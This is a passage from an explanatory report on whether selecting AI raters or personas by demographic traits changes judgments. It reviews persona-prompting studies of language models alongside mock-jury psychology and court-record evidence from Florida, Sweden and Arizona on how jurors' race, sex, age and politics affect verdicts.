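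Xu and colleagues compared jury learning with DEM-MoE on five datasets. On the toxicity data that Gordon and colleagues used, DEM-MoE had the lowest error for every demographic group, and jury learning did much worse. One possible reason is that only 40% of raters appeared in both the training and the test data, compared with 85% or more in the other datasets. The low overlap would hurt a method that relies on each rater's record, although DEM-MoE uses such records too.

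DEM-MoE did worse than a fine-tuned language model on ratings of chatbot safety, where demographic traits predicted little. It relies on people in the same group judging in similar ways, so its design helps or hurts its predictions depending on whether they do. DEM-MoE has no panel to choose, but a developer could use it to predict the votes in a system that has one.

Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *DVMap*, go further and leave out individual raters. They train a language model to predict a person's answers to the World Values Survey, which asks people around the world about their beliefs, directly from eleven traits, including country, age, income, religion and occupation. One example asks how a highly educated Chinese woman with no religion would feel about making her parents proud. A model without this training reasoned that someone like her would reject her family's expectations,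 while the trained model reasoned that in China she could be independent and still want to honor her parents.

The way Zhu and colleagues chose their training data shows how hard it is to get from traits to values. They wanted only profiles whose members agree, so they measured disagreement by the entropy of the answers,

H = −Σ p_j log p_j,

where p_j is the share of people with a given profile who chose answer j. H is zero only if everyone gave the same answer, and Zhu and colleagues discarded every case in which it was higher. But eleven traits describe people so narrowly that only about 33% of the samples shared a profile with anybody else. For the other two-thirds, the "consensus" is a single person's answer, which always has an entropy of zero.

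Even with the known disagreements removed, the trained model predicted only 48.6% of answers correctly for profiles it had not seen. Without that training, OpenAI's older GPT-4o scored 48.5% and DeepSeek-v3.2, a larger open model, scored 45.1%. The training let a small model perform about as well as much larger ones, but a user who wants the values of people like themselves would still get a wrong answer about half the time.

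### Asking a model to play a member of a group

Anyone can also tell an assistant whom to imitate without using these systems, which researchers call persona prompting. A typical template, from *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), tells the model to answer "as if you are" a certain kind of person, such as "a person with a conservative or politically right-wing view of the world". The descriptions can be crude, as in that study's use of "old people" for anyone over 45.

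*Large language models that replace human participants* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) gives two reasons to expect models to misrepresent demographic groups. First, online text seldom states its author's race or disability. A sighted person may well have written a text that mentions blind people, so a model learns what others say about a group along with what its members say. Second, training rewards a model for predicting the most likely words, which favors a group's most typical opinion over its full range of opinions.

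To test this, they compared answers from four 2023 models with answers from 3,200 people. Some of these people spoke for their own group, and others imitated a group they did not belong to. Asked what it is like to be a certain kind of person in America, the models often gave answers more like the imitators'. Six measures and four models made 24 comparisons for each identity, and the models were significantly closer to the imitators in 23 of them for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. Asked to discuss immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned being unable to see the crowds at the border.

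The models' answers also varied less than people's. GPT-4's 100 answers for each identity and question tended to cover only three of five possible positions. Raising the model's randomness setting did not solve this, because its answers became nonsensical before they became as varied as people's. Using a name such as Darnell Pierre in place of the label "Black man" often brought the answers closer to what group members said, but did not make them match.

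Too little variety is a particular problem for a panel. Suppose 55% of older women would advise the widow to move in with her son. A panel of twelve real women would probably split, perhaps seven to five, and she would learn that the question is close. Twelve copies of the same persona might all give the same advice, and she would think that women her age agree.

Angelina Wang and her co-authors did not find that personas misrepresented groups when rating toxicity. That would be good news for content filters, but they tested only three comments. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) used 1,500 comments in *LLM-as-a-Demographic* and found that personas did the most damage when rating offensiveness.

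They tested 23 open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download, against the ratings of 971 people on offensiveness, politeness and intimacy. For each text, a model spread its probability over five answers, such as "not offensive at all" to "very offensive". Occhipinti and colleagues compared this spread with the real ratings from a group, using the score

s = 1 − EMD/4.

Earth mover's distance (EMD) is the average number of steps the model's probabilities would have to move along the scale to match the group's ratings. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

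Telling instruction-tuned models to answer as a Black person lowered their match with Black raters on offensiveness by 0.074 on average, which put their answers about 0.3 steps further from the group's than with no persona. For Black women, the match fell by 0.087. Instruction-tuned models, like commercial assistants, have had extra training to follow requests.

The models exaggerated how much Black raters and women differed from the average in their offensiveness ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black raters' scores were 0.052 above the average for all raters, but the Black persona raised the models' scores by 0.080. Women's scores were only 0.003 above average, but the female persona raised the models' scores by 0.039. On politeness, Asian raters found the emails less polite than average, but the Asian persona made the models rate them as more polite.

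In models without instruction tuning, unlike those with it, a persona improved the match with every group on average, so Occhipinti and colleagues suspect that the tuning caused the difference. Larger models were no better than smaller ones at adopting a persona. Without a persona, the instruction-tuned models were closest to White and college-educated raters, so personas helped least for the users with the most reason to want a different panel. The study did not cover the strongest commercial models, which may do better.

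*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) reports similar findings. In its tests, persona prompting gave more erratic results than any other prompting method and was frequently the worst. People over 50, like the widow, were among the groups it represented poorly. It may be better to ask the model about a group instead. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) cites evidence that models are more accurate when they describe a group's range of opinion than when they play one of its members. The widow could ask what share of women her age would advise her to move, and why the others would not.

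She could also tell the assistant what she cares about, but adding her demographic details may make this work less well. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) gave about 1,200 simulated people a demographic background and a set of values taken from real respondents to the World Values Survey. The values ranged from traditional to secular, and from a focus on security to a focus on self-expression. The simulated people then discussed subjects such as the retirement age, and another language model judged which values they expressed.

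When GPT-4o played the personas, only 44.2% of them clearly expressed their assigned values in their first two conversations. The figure was 44.6% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 32.1% for Gemma 4, a small open model. When Atif and colleagues removed the demographic details and kept the values, the figures rose to 71%, 68.3% and 39%.

Those gains are probably overestimates. The second test used only 82 personas, which the researchers chose to cover every combination of values evenly, while the first group's mix of values followed the survey. Personas with instructions to be persuasive also had three to five times the odds of failing to express their values, so demographics were not the only interference. Still, the two larger models improved by more than 20 percentage points, which suggests that a model may act on what it associates with a 68-year-old widow even when a particular widow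 has told it something else.

### What users can set today

The settings in mainstream assistants mostly control the style of answers. ChatGPT has had five settings for how it talks to the user since December 2025, according to *These settings make ChatGPT stop sounding like a cheerleader* (Komando, 2026). *ChatGPT Personality Settings* (Life Happens!, 2026) lists tone, warmth, enthusiasm, emojis and structure. None of these settings lets the user choose the people whose judgments shaped the answers.

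ChatGPT also has custom instructions, where users can write standing requests in their own words. Caswell (2026) recommends them in *3 hidden ChatGPT settings most people never turn on*. Other companies offer something similar. El Plural's *Cómo cambiar la personalidad de tu IA* (2026) covers eight assistants, including Gemini, Claude, Copilot and Grok, and explains that some have permanent settings while others depend more on projects or well-written prompts.

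Persona prompting needs only a free-text box. The widow can ask her assistant to answer every question as a 68-year-old Catholic woman would, and it will probably try. But nobody will have consulted any such women, and she can't tell how far the answers are from what they would have told her. The manager can get closer to a real panel with Gordon and colleagues' method, which uses the records of actual raters, but he would need a dataset that includes the raters' traits and someone who can train the model.

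## Mock-trial experiments: do jurors' traits predict their verdicts?

If the manager replaces a mixed panel with a panel of men, decisions about harassment will change only if men and women judge the messages differently. Psychologists have long studied a similar question with mock trials, in which volunteers act as jurors.

In a mock-trial experiment, volunteers read a summary of a case or watch a filmed trial, then say whether the defendant is guilty. To see whether jurors' traits matter, researchers record the volunteers' sex, race, age and attitudes and compare their verdicts. To see whether the defendant's traits matter, they change a detail such as the defendant's race and keep the rest of the case the same. Everyone judges the same evidence, which almost never happens in real courts. But researchers can't assign a volunteer's sex or race, so a difference between women's and men's verdicts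 may come from something else that differs between them, such as their experience of crime.

### What a small correlation means

Dennis Devine and David Caughlin's *Do They Matter?* (2014) is a meta-analysis, which averages the findings of earlier studies. It combined 464 results from 272 studies to calculate how strongly each of eleven personal characteristics correlated with judgments of guilt. A correlation, written r, is 0 if a trait doesn't help predict the verdict and 1 if it predicts the verdict perfectly. The average correlations ranged from 0 to 0.22.

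The two juror characteristics that best predicted verdicts were attitudes. Trust in the legal system had a correlation of 0.22 with verdicts, and authoritarianism, roughly a readiness to obey authority and punish people who defy it, had one of 0.17. Sex had a weak but statistically significant effect. Women convicted slightly more often than men, particularly in studies of students, according to *Greater Knowledge Enhances Complainant Credibility and Increases Jury Convictions* (Goodman-Delahunty, Martschuk and colleagues, 2021). Some studies have found that older jurors convict more often, but *Juror characteristics on trial* (2023) and *Intimate partner rape* (2026) cite others that found no link between age and verdict.

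Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in verdicts that goes with the trait. For authoritarianism this is 0.17², or about 3%. Another way to picture it is to suppose that half of all jurors vote guilty and that the trait divides them into two equal groups. The groups' conviction rates are then

50% ± r/2,

which for r = 0.17 means 58.5% in one group and 41.5% in the other. Someone who guessed each juror's vote from this trait would be right 58.5% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

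The psychologist Phoebe Ellsworth found a similar figure for attitudes to the death penalty, which account for about 4% of the variation in verdicts. In *Some Steps Between Attitudes and Verdicts* (2003), she compares predicting a verdict from these attitudes to using a baseball player's batting average to predict whether he will get a hit the next time he bats.

Ellsworth points out that in most trials the jurors' first vote is not unanimous, although they have all heard the same evidence. Differences between the jurors must therefore matter, but they may be differences that no questionnaire would pick up. One juror may have slept badly and missed the afternoon's testimony, while another may hunt and so follow the evidence about a bullet closely.

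A trait that only weakly predicts individual votes can also have a strong effect on a panel's verdict. Suppose twelve raters vote independently on a close question. The panel will produce a guilty majority 62% of the time if each rater has a 58.5% chance of voting "guilty", but only 19% of the time if each has a 41.5% chance. A difference of 17 percentage points between individuals produces a difference of about 44 points between panels.

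This happens only when opinion is closely divided, because otherwise panels from both groups nearly always reach the same verdict. The manager's choice of panel could therefore decide many borderline complaints without affecting obvious ones.

### Judging someone from one's own group

The manager may also expect men to go easier on other men. Psychologists call this the similarity-leniency effect, and most research on it concerns race. *Racial bias in mock juror decision-making* (Mitchell, Haw and colleagues, 2005) is a meta-analysis of how jurors treated defendants of their own race and of other races. It covered 34 studies with 7,397 participants, according to *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making*.

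Jurors were slightly more likely to convict a defendant of another race. The effect size, d, was 0.09, meaning the gap between the two averages was 9% of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much individual judgments vary. For recommended sentences, d was 0.18. Hunt (2015) reports in *Race, Ethnicity, and Culture in Jury Decision Making* that both effects were stronger among Black jurors than White jurors. The bias was larger when volunteers rated guilt on a scale instead of choosing a verdict, and when they received no instructions from a judge. Mitchell and colleagues (2017) later corrected the original paper's appendices, in which some studies' results had the wrong sign and other values were wrong or missing.

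Devine and Caughlin found a less even pattern. White jurors were harsher on Latino defendants than on White ones (d = 0.22) but showed no significant bias against Black defendants. Black jurors were harsher on White defendants than on Black ones (d = 0.26). For two groups of equal size, the formula r = d/√(d² + 4) converts these results to the scale used for the attitudes. The first four rows below come from Devine and Caughlin, and the last from Mitchell and colleagues.

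| Comparison | r | Variation explained | Conviction rates, if half of all votes are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurors with more or less trust in the legal system | 0.22 | 4.8% | 61% and 39% |
| More or less authoritarian jurors | 0.17 | 2.9% | 58.5% and 41.5% |
| Black jurors judging White or Black defendants | 0.13 | 1.7% | 56.4% and 43.6% |
| White jurors judging Latino or White defendants | 0.11 | 1.2% | 55.5% and 44.5% |
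| Jurors judging defendants of another race or their own | 0.045 | 0.2% | 52.2% and 47.8% |

The experiments' methods may partly explain the lack of measured bias among White jurors. Hunt suggests that White volunteers may take care not to appear prejudiced because they know researchers are studying them. Many experiments also try to increase or reduce bias, and averaging the two kinds can hide both effects.

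In *Race in the Courtroom*, Sommers and Ellsworth (2000) found the same pattern in cases with an obvious racial element. In one of their cases, described in The Jury Expert (2010), a mugger told his victim to go back to his own neighborhood. Black volunteers were less likely to convict a Black defendant than a White one, while White volunteers treated the two alike. In several later studies, White jurors were more likely to convict Black defendants when nothing in the case drew attention to race. But *Can explicit instructions reduce expressions of implicit bias* reports that the earlier findings of bias did not replicate, perhaps because people have become more aware of their bias and correct for it.

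Jurors can be lenient toward their own group for reasons other than favoritism. Hunt cites the argument that Black jurors allow for the possibility that police and courts have discriminated against a Black defendant. If those jurors are right about the discrimination, they are using relevant knowledge, as Phillips would expect. A mock trial can't settle whether knowledge or favoritism explains the leniency, because an invented case usually has no true answer to check the verdict against.

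People are sometimes harsher on members of their own group. In *Defendant-Juror Similarity and Mock Juror Judgments*, Kerr, Hymes and colleagues (1995) predicted that jurors would favor a similar defendant when the evidence was weak but turn against him when it was strong. Psychologists call the second reaction the black sheep effect, in which a group treats a member who disgraces it worse than it would treat an outsider.

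Kerr and colleagues' first experiment used 66 male students, all devoted Christians or Jews, who read about a child molestation case. The students were more lenient toward a defendant of their own religion, however strong the evidence was. The researchers thought that even their strong evidence might have been too weak, and that they should have led the students to expect to discuss the case with a jury.

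A second experiment, with 168 students in the Detroit area, varied race instead of religion, along with the strength of the evidence and the expected racial makeup of the jury. When the evidence was strong, students were more likely to convict a defendant of their own race than one of another race, but only if they expected to be in the racial minority on their jury.

This is one small experiment, and the effect appeared only under a particular combination of conditions. If the effect is real, identity matching would prevent it, because jurors became harsher when they were in the minority, and nobody is in the minority on a panel drawn entirely from one group. The manager's all-male panel would keep any leniency toward men but lose this check on it.

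### The same trait in different cases

Jurors' sex predicts verdicts poorly in general but better in certain trials. *Gentlewomen of the Jury* (Rotenstein and Hans, 2023) found few overall differences between male and female jurors, but reliable ones in cases of sexual assault, child abuse and domestic violence, and in cases where the death penalty is possible. In James Schutte and Harmon Hosch's meta-analysis of 19 studies of rape trials and 17 of child sexual abuse trials, women were more likely than men to convict in both kinds of trial.

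But Rotenstein and Hans also describe experiments in which women were more lenient than men toward a woman who had killed her abuser. In one of these, by Emily Hodell and colleagues, women convicted her much less often if she killed him six hours after a confrontation than if she waited three days. Men convicted her at high rates in both versions. Averaging over many kinds of cases can hide such differences, because women's sympathy for victims leads to more convictions in some trials and fewer in others.

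The same attitude can also predict opposite verdicts in different kinds of cases. Ellsworth notes that supporters of the death penalty are more likely than opponents to convict in trials for serious felonies, but there is some evidence that they are less likely to convict drunk drivers.

Sexual harassment, the manager's subject, is one on which jurors' sex matters. Rotenstein and Hans report that men and women on juries see such cases differently, so an all-male panel might well reach different decisions from a mixed one. The widow has less reason to expect matching by age to make a difference. Mock trials also have little bearing on her question, because she is deciding whether to live with her son, not judging a legal case.

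When jurors' sex does predict their verdicts, the reason may be that men and women hold different beliefs. In an experiment described in Forensic Magazine's *False Beliefs about Prevalence of Crime Influence Juries*, women were more likely than men to believe the victim in a child sexual assault case and to convict. Women also thought the crime was more common, and the researchers concluded from a statistical analysis that this belief explained the difference in verdicts.

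*Stranger Rape or Impromptu Consensual Sex* (Willmott and Woodhams, 2025) compared jurors' sex and beliefs as predictors of their verdicts. The researchers showed 156 people a filmed reconstruction of a real rape trial and divided them into 13 juries of twelve. Beforehand, the volunteers answered 30 questions about rape myths, which are false or prejudiced beliefs that excuse rape or blame its victims. Before the juries discussed the case, men were more likely to vote not guilty, and so were people who accepted more of these myths. After the discussion, belief in the myths still predicted the votes, but sex no longer did. Even with attitudes and personality included, the researchers' model classified only 64% of the pre-discussion votes correctly.

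Jurors' beliefs, unlike their sex, can change during a trial. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues showed a filmed child sexual assault trial to 885 Australians who had reported for jury duty and then been released. Some heard an expert or a judge explain how abused children commonly behave, including that they often delay reporting the abuse. The judge's explanation improved jurors' knowledge the most, and jurors who knew more were more likely to convict. A company worried that its raters misunderstand harassment could likewise inform them, or ask what they believe, before choosing them by sex.

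### The business of predicting jurors

Trial lawyers rely heavily on demographic traits when choosing jurors. *A Multidimensional Examination of Jury Composition* traces to the defense lawyer Clarence Darrow an old maxim that jury selection decides the outcome before anyone hears the evidence. In 1936 Darrow advised defense lawyers to avoid women jurors altogether, but another lawyer recommended women to the defense because he thought they were more sympathetic.

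Lawyers still follow such guesses when they strike jurors. Rotenstein and Hans cite a study of 35 death-penalty trials in South Carolina, in which prosecutors struck 33% of the Black men and 10% of the White men they could have removed. Defense lawyers struck 6% and 42%, respectively. These gaps are far larger than the average differences in mock jurors' verdicts, although death-penalty trials may divide jurors more than most trials do.

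Since the 1970s, consultants have offered a more systematic version called scientific jury selection. They survey people in the area where the trial will be held about their backgrounds and their views on issues in the case. They then look for traits that correlate with views favorable to the lawyer's side and tell the lawyer which potential jurors to strike. Ellsworth writes that many of these consultants are social scientists who combine surveys with intuition.

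Ellsworth calls the research on these jury-selection techniques "scanty" and concludes that it does not suggest they give a side much control over the verdict. Lawyers' own methods have not done well either. In a study published in 1965, Dale Broeder watched lawyers question potential jurors and later interviewed people who had served. He judged the questioning "grossly ineffective" at removing unfavorable jurors, or even at bringing out the facts that would have identified them.

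Weak correlations are enough to explain this. Suppose half of all potential jurors would convict, and a defense lawyer uses ten strikes on people from the more conviction-prone group. If the correlation between group and verdict is 0.17, an average of 5.85 of those ten people would have voted guilty, compared with five if the lawyer had struck people at random. The consultant's advice removes less than one extra guilty vote on average, and the lawyer never learns how little it helped, because nobody records how the people who were struck would have voted.

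Jury consultants rely on traits because they have no record of potential jurors' past verdicts. AI developers are in a much better position because they often have records of raters' past labels. Such records gave jury learning most of its advantage over an ordinary classifier, and a developer who has them has little reason to use race or sex as a substitute.

### How far mock jurors resemble real ones

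Mock jurors know that nobody will go to prison. Many are students, and Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues found in earlier work that students and community volunteers differ in age, education, parenthood and attitudes from people who answer a jury summons. Willmott and Woodhams's volunteers watched a realistic trial and deliberated, but their average age was only 23.

Many experiments also leave out deliberation. Research reviews suggest that jurors' earlier attitudes can have less influence when they discuss the case, or when they watch a filmed trial instead of reading a summary. In one study of real jurors, attitudes correlated more strongly with the verdicts they favored before deliberation than with those they favored afterward. But discussion does not always remove a bias. In Willmott and Woodhams's juries, for example, rape myths persisted.

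Researchers also dispute how common such beliefs are among real jurors. In 2020 the British researcher Cheryl Thomas reported on 771 people who had just finished jury service. Far fewer of them endorsed rape myths than earlier research had suggested, and Thomas concluded that claims of widespread juror bias in sexual offense cases were "not valid". Willmott and Woodhams object that Thomas asked only a few questions, after the trials were over, and never tested whether the answers were related to verdicts.

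These weaknesses matter less if the aim is to predict AI raters. Like mock jurors, people who label comments for pay work alone, read a short text and face no defendant, so mock jurors may resemble raters more than they resemble real jurors. But raters decide whether a joke is offensive or an answer is fair, and evidence can't settle those questions the way it can settle whether something happened, which is mostly what mock jurors decide. Demographic traits might therefore predict raters' judgments better than they predict verdicts.

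## Court records: what happens when a jury's composition changes by chance or by rule

Court records, unlike mock trials, show how people decide when a verdict has real consequences. But comparing juries with Black members to juries without them can be misleading, because lawyers shape each jury with peremptory strikes, and their choices depend on the case. Suppose prosecutors try harder to remove Black jurors when the evidence is weak. Juries without Black members would then hear more weak cases and might acquit more often, which would make White jurors look more lenient than they are.

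Researchers avoid this problem by studying changes in a jury's composition that are unrelated to the evidence. These changes can come from a court's random draw of names or from a new rule that applies to every trial.

### How a random draw works like an experiment

Lawyers have no say in whose name comes up for jury service. By chance, one day's pool may include three Black people and the next day's none. Over many trials, the cases that go to each kind of pool should be alike on average in their evidence, charges and defendants, as patients are when a coin toss decides who gets a drug. If conviction rates still differ, the pools must have caused the difference.

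Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson (2010), in *The Impact of Jury Race in Criminal Trials*, applied this idea to felony trials in two Florida counties, Sarasota and Lake. They had asked every felony court in fifteen states for records, but most had no data on jurors' race or couldn't provide it. In both counties, a computer program with no information about the cases picks names from a list of licensed drivers, then chooses about 27 of those who report to court as the pool for each trial. Strikes and excuses reduce the pool to six jurors and up to two alternates.

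If jury pools are drawn at random, facts about a case should not predict who is in its pool. Anwar and colleagues checked 48 possible links, such as whether pools in robbery cases included fewer Black people. Two were statistically significant at the 5% level, about as many as chance alone would produce.

### Race in two Florida counties

Black people made up less than 5% of eligible jurors in these counties, so 36% of the pools had no Black member, and most of the others had only one or two. The 712 trials in the main analysis produced these conviction rates, where a conviction means a guilty verdict on at least one charge:

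| Defendant | No Black people in the pool | At least one Black person in the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 81% (100 of 124) | 71% (148 of 209) |
| White | 66% (86 of 131) | 73% (180 of 248) |

Anwar and colleagues found that juries drawn from pools with no Black members convicted Black defendants 16 percentage points more often than White defendants, after adjusting for the pool's age and sex, the county and the year. When the pool included at least one Black person, the gap disappeared. The standard error is large enough that the true reduction in the gap could be anywhere from about 2 to 31 points.

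The pattern appeared in both counties but not for every crime. In drug cases, the conviction rate was 24 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants when the pool had no Black members, and the gap reversed when it had at least one. In property cases, the pool's racial makeup made no significant difference. Each comparison rests on only about 150 trials.

Only about 40% of the trials with a Black person in the jury pool had one on the jury. Anwar and colleagues suggest that Black members of the pool can affect a verdict even when a lawyer removes them. Suppose a pool has ten White people, ranked from 1 (least likely to convict) to 10 (most likely), and each side can remove two. The prosecutor removes 1 and 2, the defense removes 9 and 10, and the six remaining jurors have an average rank of 5.5. If a Black person who is even less likely to convict, ranked 0, replaces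 person 6, the prosecutor removes 0 and 1 instead, and person 2 gets a seat. The jury is still all White, but it is more lenient, with an average rank of 4.8.

An AI panel whose members nobody can strike would not have this effect, so the Florida figures don't show how much a similar change would alter its decisions. Juries also hear mostly disputed cases, in which a few votes matter most, because prosecutors tend to drop hopeless cases and defendants facing overwhelming evidence often plead guilty.

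The makeup of a small jury depends heavily on chance. If a minority makes up 10% of the population, a random jury of six has a 47% chance of including at least one minority member, compared with 72% for a jury of twelve. Anwar and colleagues therefore suggest larger juries, which would make verdicts less erratic. Jury learning addresses the same problem by drawing 100 panels and using the median result.

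### Age and sex

The same three economists used the Florida trials to study age in *A Fair and Impartial Jury?* (2012). Jury pools that were older by chance led to more convictions. Prosecutors tended to strike younger people and defense lawyers older ones, so both sides seem to have understood how age affected verdicts in these courts.

In *The Effect of Own-Gender Juries on Conviction Rates*, Mark Hoekstra and Brittany Street used records from two large Florida counties to study how jurors' sex affects convictions. They relied on the fact that the courts randomize both who is in the jury pool and the order in which its members come up for selection. People early in the order are more likely to be seated. On drug charges, a 10-percentage-point rise in the expected share of jurors of the defendant's own sex lowered the conviction rate by 18 percentage points. They found no effect on other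 charges.

This is a very large effect for a small change, since 10% of a six-person jury is less than one seat. It is also unexpected in drug cases. Mock trials suggest that jurors' sex matters most in cases such as sexual assault and domestic violence, and they offer no obvious reason why it would matter especially in drug cases. The result is evidence that jurors can favor their own sex, but the size of the effect needs confirmation from other courts.

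### Income, religion and the strength of the evidence

*A Multidimensional Examination of Jury Composition, Trial Outcomes, and Attorney Preferences* (Lehmann and Smith, 2013) uses data on jurors' income and religion, which Florida's records lack. The data come from questionnaires that jurors, judges and lawyers filled out after felony trials in 2000 and 2001 in Los Angeles, the Bronx, Washington, D.C., and Maricopa County, Arizona. The judges also rated how strongly the evidence favored each side.

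But Lehmann and Smith couldn't use a random draw, because the data cover only the jurors who served, not the pools they came from. They tried to remove the influence of lawyers striking potential jurors by adjusting for the charges, the evidence, the lawyers' experience and the way the court questioned jurors. This works only if the adjustments capture everything that affects both the choice of jurors and the verdict.

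The comparison of jurors in the same trial is more reliable because those jurors heard the same evidence. Before deliberating, Black jurors typically rated the evidence about a quarter to a third of a point more favorable to the defense on a seven-point scale than other jurors did. Jurors with higher incomes leaned slightly toward the prosecution. An income difference of roughly $100,000 would match the difference between Black and other jurors. Religious jurors trusted the police more and thought the prosecution's case was stronger.

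Lehmann and Smith compared the effect of jury composition on verdicts with the effect of evidence. Strengthening the prosecution's evidence by one standard deviation, or 1.36 points on the judge's seven-point scale, reduced acquittals about as much as replacing four Black jurors out of twelve with non-Black jurors. Raising every juror's income by about 40% would have a similar effect.

These equivalents are rough. Elsewhere in the paper, a change in evidence twice as large corresponds to between three and six Black jurors. The most detailed model also uses only 93 trials and makes many adjustments. It links more Black jurors to fewer acquittals when the defendant was Black and the victim was not, a result that Lehmann and Smith consider unreliable. The comparison with evidence comes partly from the same model, so it is somewhat doubtful too.

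Lehmann and Smith also tested whether lawyers knew which jurors would help them. They measured how much each lawyer liked the jury by using the lawyer's rating of the adequacy of jury selection, and included only ratings given before the verdict. Prosecutors preferred richer juries and defense lawyers preferred poorer ones, which fits the evidence about jurors' leanings. But defense lawyers strongly preferred women, even though female jurors tended to rate the prosecutor's skill more highly than male jurors did. The manager could be just as wrong about men's leniency. Neither side showed a clear preference about religion, perhaps because lawyers can't easily see how religious someone is.

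Lehmann and Smith found that older juries convicted on fewer counts, which contradicts the Florida study. They suggest that the Florida result may partly reflect income, because older people tend to earn more and richer jurors favor the prosecution. Their own result may instead reflect how lawyers chose jurors. The Florida design is more useful for someone choosing a panel by age, because older raters also bring the higher incomes and other traits that tend to come with age, and a random draw measures the combined effect.

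### Political parties in a Swedish court

Swedish courts provide a cleaner test in one respect, because lawyers don't strike anyone from the panel. In serious criminal cases, one professional judge sits with three lay judges. Local councils appoint the lay judges for four years from political parties' nominees. All four votes count equally, and the verdict need not be unanimous.

Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson (2015), in *Politics in the Courtroom*, studied 956 cases from Gothenburg, mostly assaults, threats and other crimes against people. Court staff try to balance each group of three lay judges by sex, age and party, so the groups are not random. But staff set the groups' schedules before anyone knows which cases will come up, and usually send the groups to courtrooms in numerical order. The researchers found almost no link between a group's makeup and the cases it received.

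They focused on parties at the political extremes, including the Sweden Democrats, a nationalist, anti-immigration party. In national surveys, the party's supporters were 24 percentage points more likely than Social Democrats to favor harsher sentences. A Sweden Democrat's presence on the jury raised the share of charges ending in conviction by 17 percentage points if the defendant had an Arabic-sounding name. It had no significant effect for other defendants and did not raise convictions overall.

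Members of the Left Party, which has a feminist platform, also affected only certain cases. Having one on the panel raised the conviction rate by 14 percentage points when the victim was female but had no significant effect when the victim was male. As with jurors' sex in mock trials, an average over all cases can hide strong effects in some of them.

The data include 255 defendants with Arabic-sounding names, and a Sweden Democrat sat on about 9% of panels, so only about 23 of these defendants would have faced one. A handful of unusual cases could therefore change the estimate for this group considerably. Anwar and colleagues also found that Sweden Democrats raised convictions of defendants under 21 by 16 points, although the party had no explicit position on young defendants. Some differences can appear by chance when researchers test several kinds of cases. But the finding on Arabic-sounding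 names has outside support from Marten (2015), who found that Swedish asylum appeals were more likely to fail when a Sweden Democrat was on the panel.

Because each lay judge sat with different colleagues over time, Anwar and colleagues could study how the judges influenced one another. Centrists moved toward the views of colleagues from either extreme. But according to a simulation, most of the effect on verdicts came from the extreme members' own votes. Centrists who sided with a Sweden Democrat rarely changed the outcome, and often seem to have joined an existing majority. Left Party members affected verdicts more through their colleagues, and at least a third of the shift in those colleagues' votes changed verdicts. Preventing AI raters from talking to one another would therefore remove only part of such a bias.

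### Arizona abolishes peremptory strikes

On January 1, 2022, Arizona became the first US state to abolish peremptory strikes, mainly to prevent racial discrimination in jury selection. Judges can still remove jurors for cause. The change lets researchers test what happens when people with a stake in a decision can no longer filter who makes it.

Halper and Kashner (2024), in *The Effect of Jury Selection on Convictions by Race*, collected criminal court records from Maricopa County, where more than 60% of Arizonans live. For comparison they used New Mexico, which kept peremptory strikes. In each place they calculated the gap between the conviction rates of Hispanic and non-Hispanic defendants in jury trials, adjusting for the type of charge and the year. The effect of the new rule is then

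(Arizona's gap after − Arizona's gap before) − (New Mexico's gap after − New Mexico's gap before).

In Maricopa County, the conviction rate for Hispanic defendants went from 7.5 points above that of other defendants to 5.6 points below, a change of −13.1 points. New Mexico's gap barely changed, from 0.0 to 0.2 points. Subtracting New Mexico's change removes the influence of anything that affected both places equally, as the pandemic may have done. This gives an estimated effect of −13.3 points, with a margin of error from about −4 to −23.

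The result could be misleading if different cases went to trial after the change. For example, Hispanic defendants with strong defenses might have become more willing to face a jury. Halper and Kashner found no significant change in how often Hispanic and other defendants pleaded guilty or went to trial, but they couldn't measure the strength of the cases. They also had to guess defendants' ethnicity from their surnames.

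As a further check, they looked at trials that a judge decides without a jury, which the new rule should not affect. They found no significant change, but this is weak reassurance because there were few such trials. The estimate was a rise of 7.7 points with a standard error of 22.2, so the check could have missed even a change as large as the one in jury trials.

A comparison of individual judges' courtrooms is more persuasive. Before 2022, courtrooms where juries convicted Hispanic defendants unusually often in one four-year period tended to do so in the next. This pattern disappeared after the change. That fits the idea that strikes had helped maintain the gap, for instance because some judges were more lenient with prosecutors than others.

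Halper and Kashner had no information about the jurors. In *Arizona's Elimination of Peremptory Challenges*, McMurdie, Carroll and colleagues fill part of this gap by comparing Maricopa County's juries in 2019 and 2022. Paul McMurdie is an Arizona appeals judge who co-wrote the petition to abolish peremptory challenges, so he had an interest in the outcome. In criminal trials, the number of jurors who identified as people of color rose by 6%, and the number who identified as Hispanic rose by 15%. In civil trials, the number of jurors of color rose by 15%, but the number of Hispanic jurors fell by 4%.

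Other changes may have contributed. Arizona raised jurors' pay in September 2022, courts used written questionnaires more, and the pandemic may have affected who was willing to serve. But the drop in the share of people of color from the pool to the final jury was also smaller than in 2019, by about a third in criminal cases. This suggests that the selection process itself had changed.

Even so, the increase in Hispanic jurors looks too small to explain a 13-point change in verdicts by itself. If Hispanic people had held 20% of jury seats before, a 15% increase would bring them to 23%, or about a third of a seat more on a jury of twelve. The true effect on verdicts may be nearer the low end of Halper and Kashner's range, or strikes may have mattered mainly by determining which Hispanic and White people served. A prosecutor who removes the most skeptical person from each group can change the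 verdict while leaving the jury's ethnic make-up the same.

McMurdie and colleagues found no sign that the new rule let biased jurors slip through and made verdicts harder to reach, as opponents had predicted. Juries failed to agree in 27 of 409 criminal trials in 2019 and 13 of 195 in 2022, just under 7% in both years. Choosing a jury took 0.78 days on average, compared with 0.72 before the change. The overall conviction rate fell only from 81.9% to 79.0%, but that does not contradict Halper and Kashner, because the overall rate can stay nearly the same while convictions fall for one group and rise for another, as they did in Florida.

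### Different verdicts are not necessarily better verdicts

The Florida records don't include the strength of the evidence in each case, so we can't tell whether conviction rates of 71% and 73% are fairer than 81% and 66%. If prosecutors brought weaker cases against Black defendants than against White ones, equal rates would still be unfair to Black defendants. If they brought stronger cases against Black defendants, some gap would be justified. In Arizona, too, a gap that went against Hispanic defendants became one in their favor, and we can't tell from the data which was closer to the truth.

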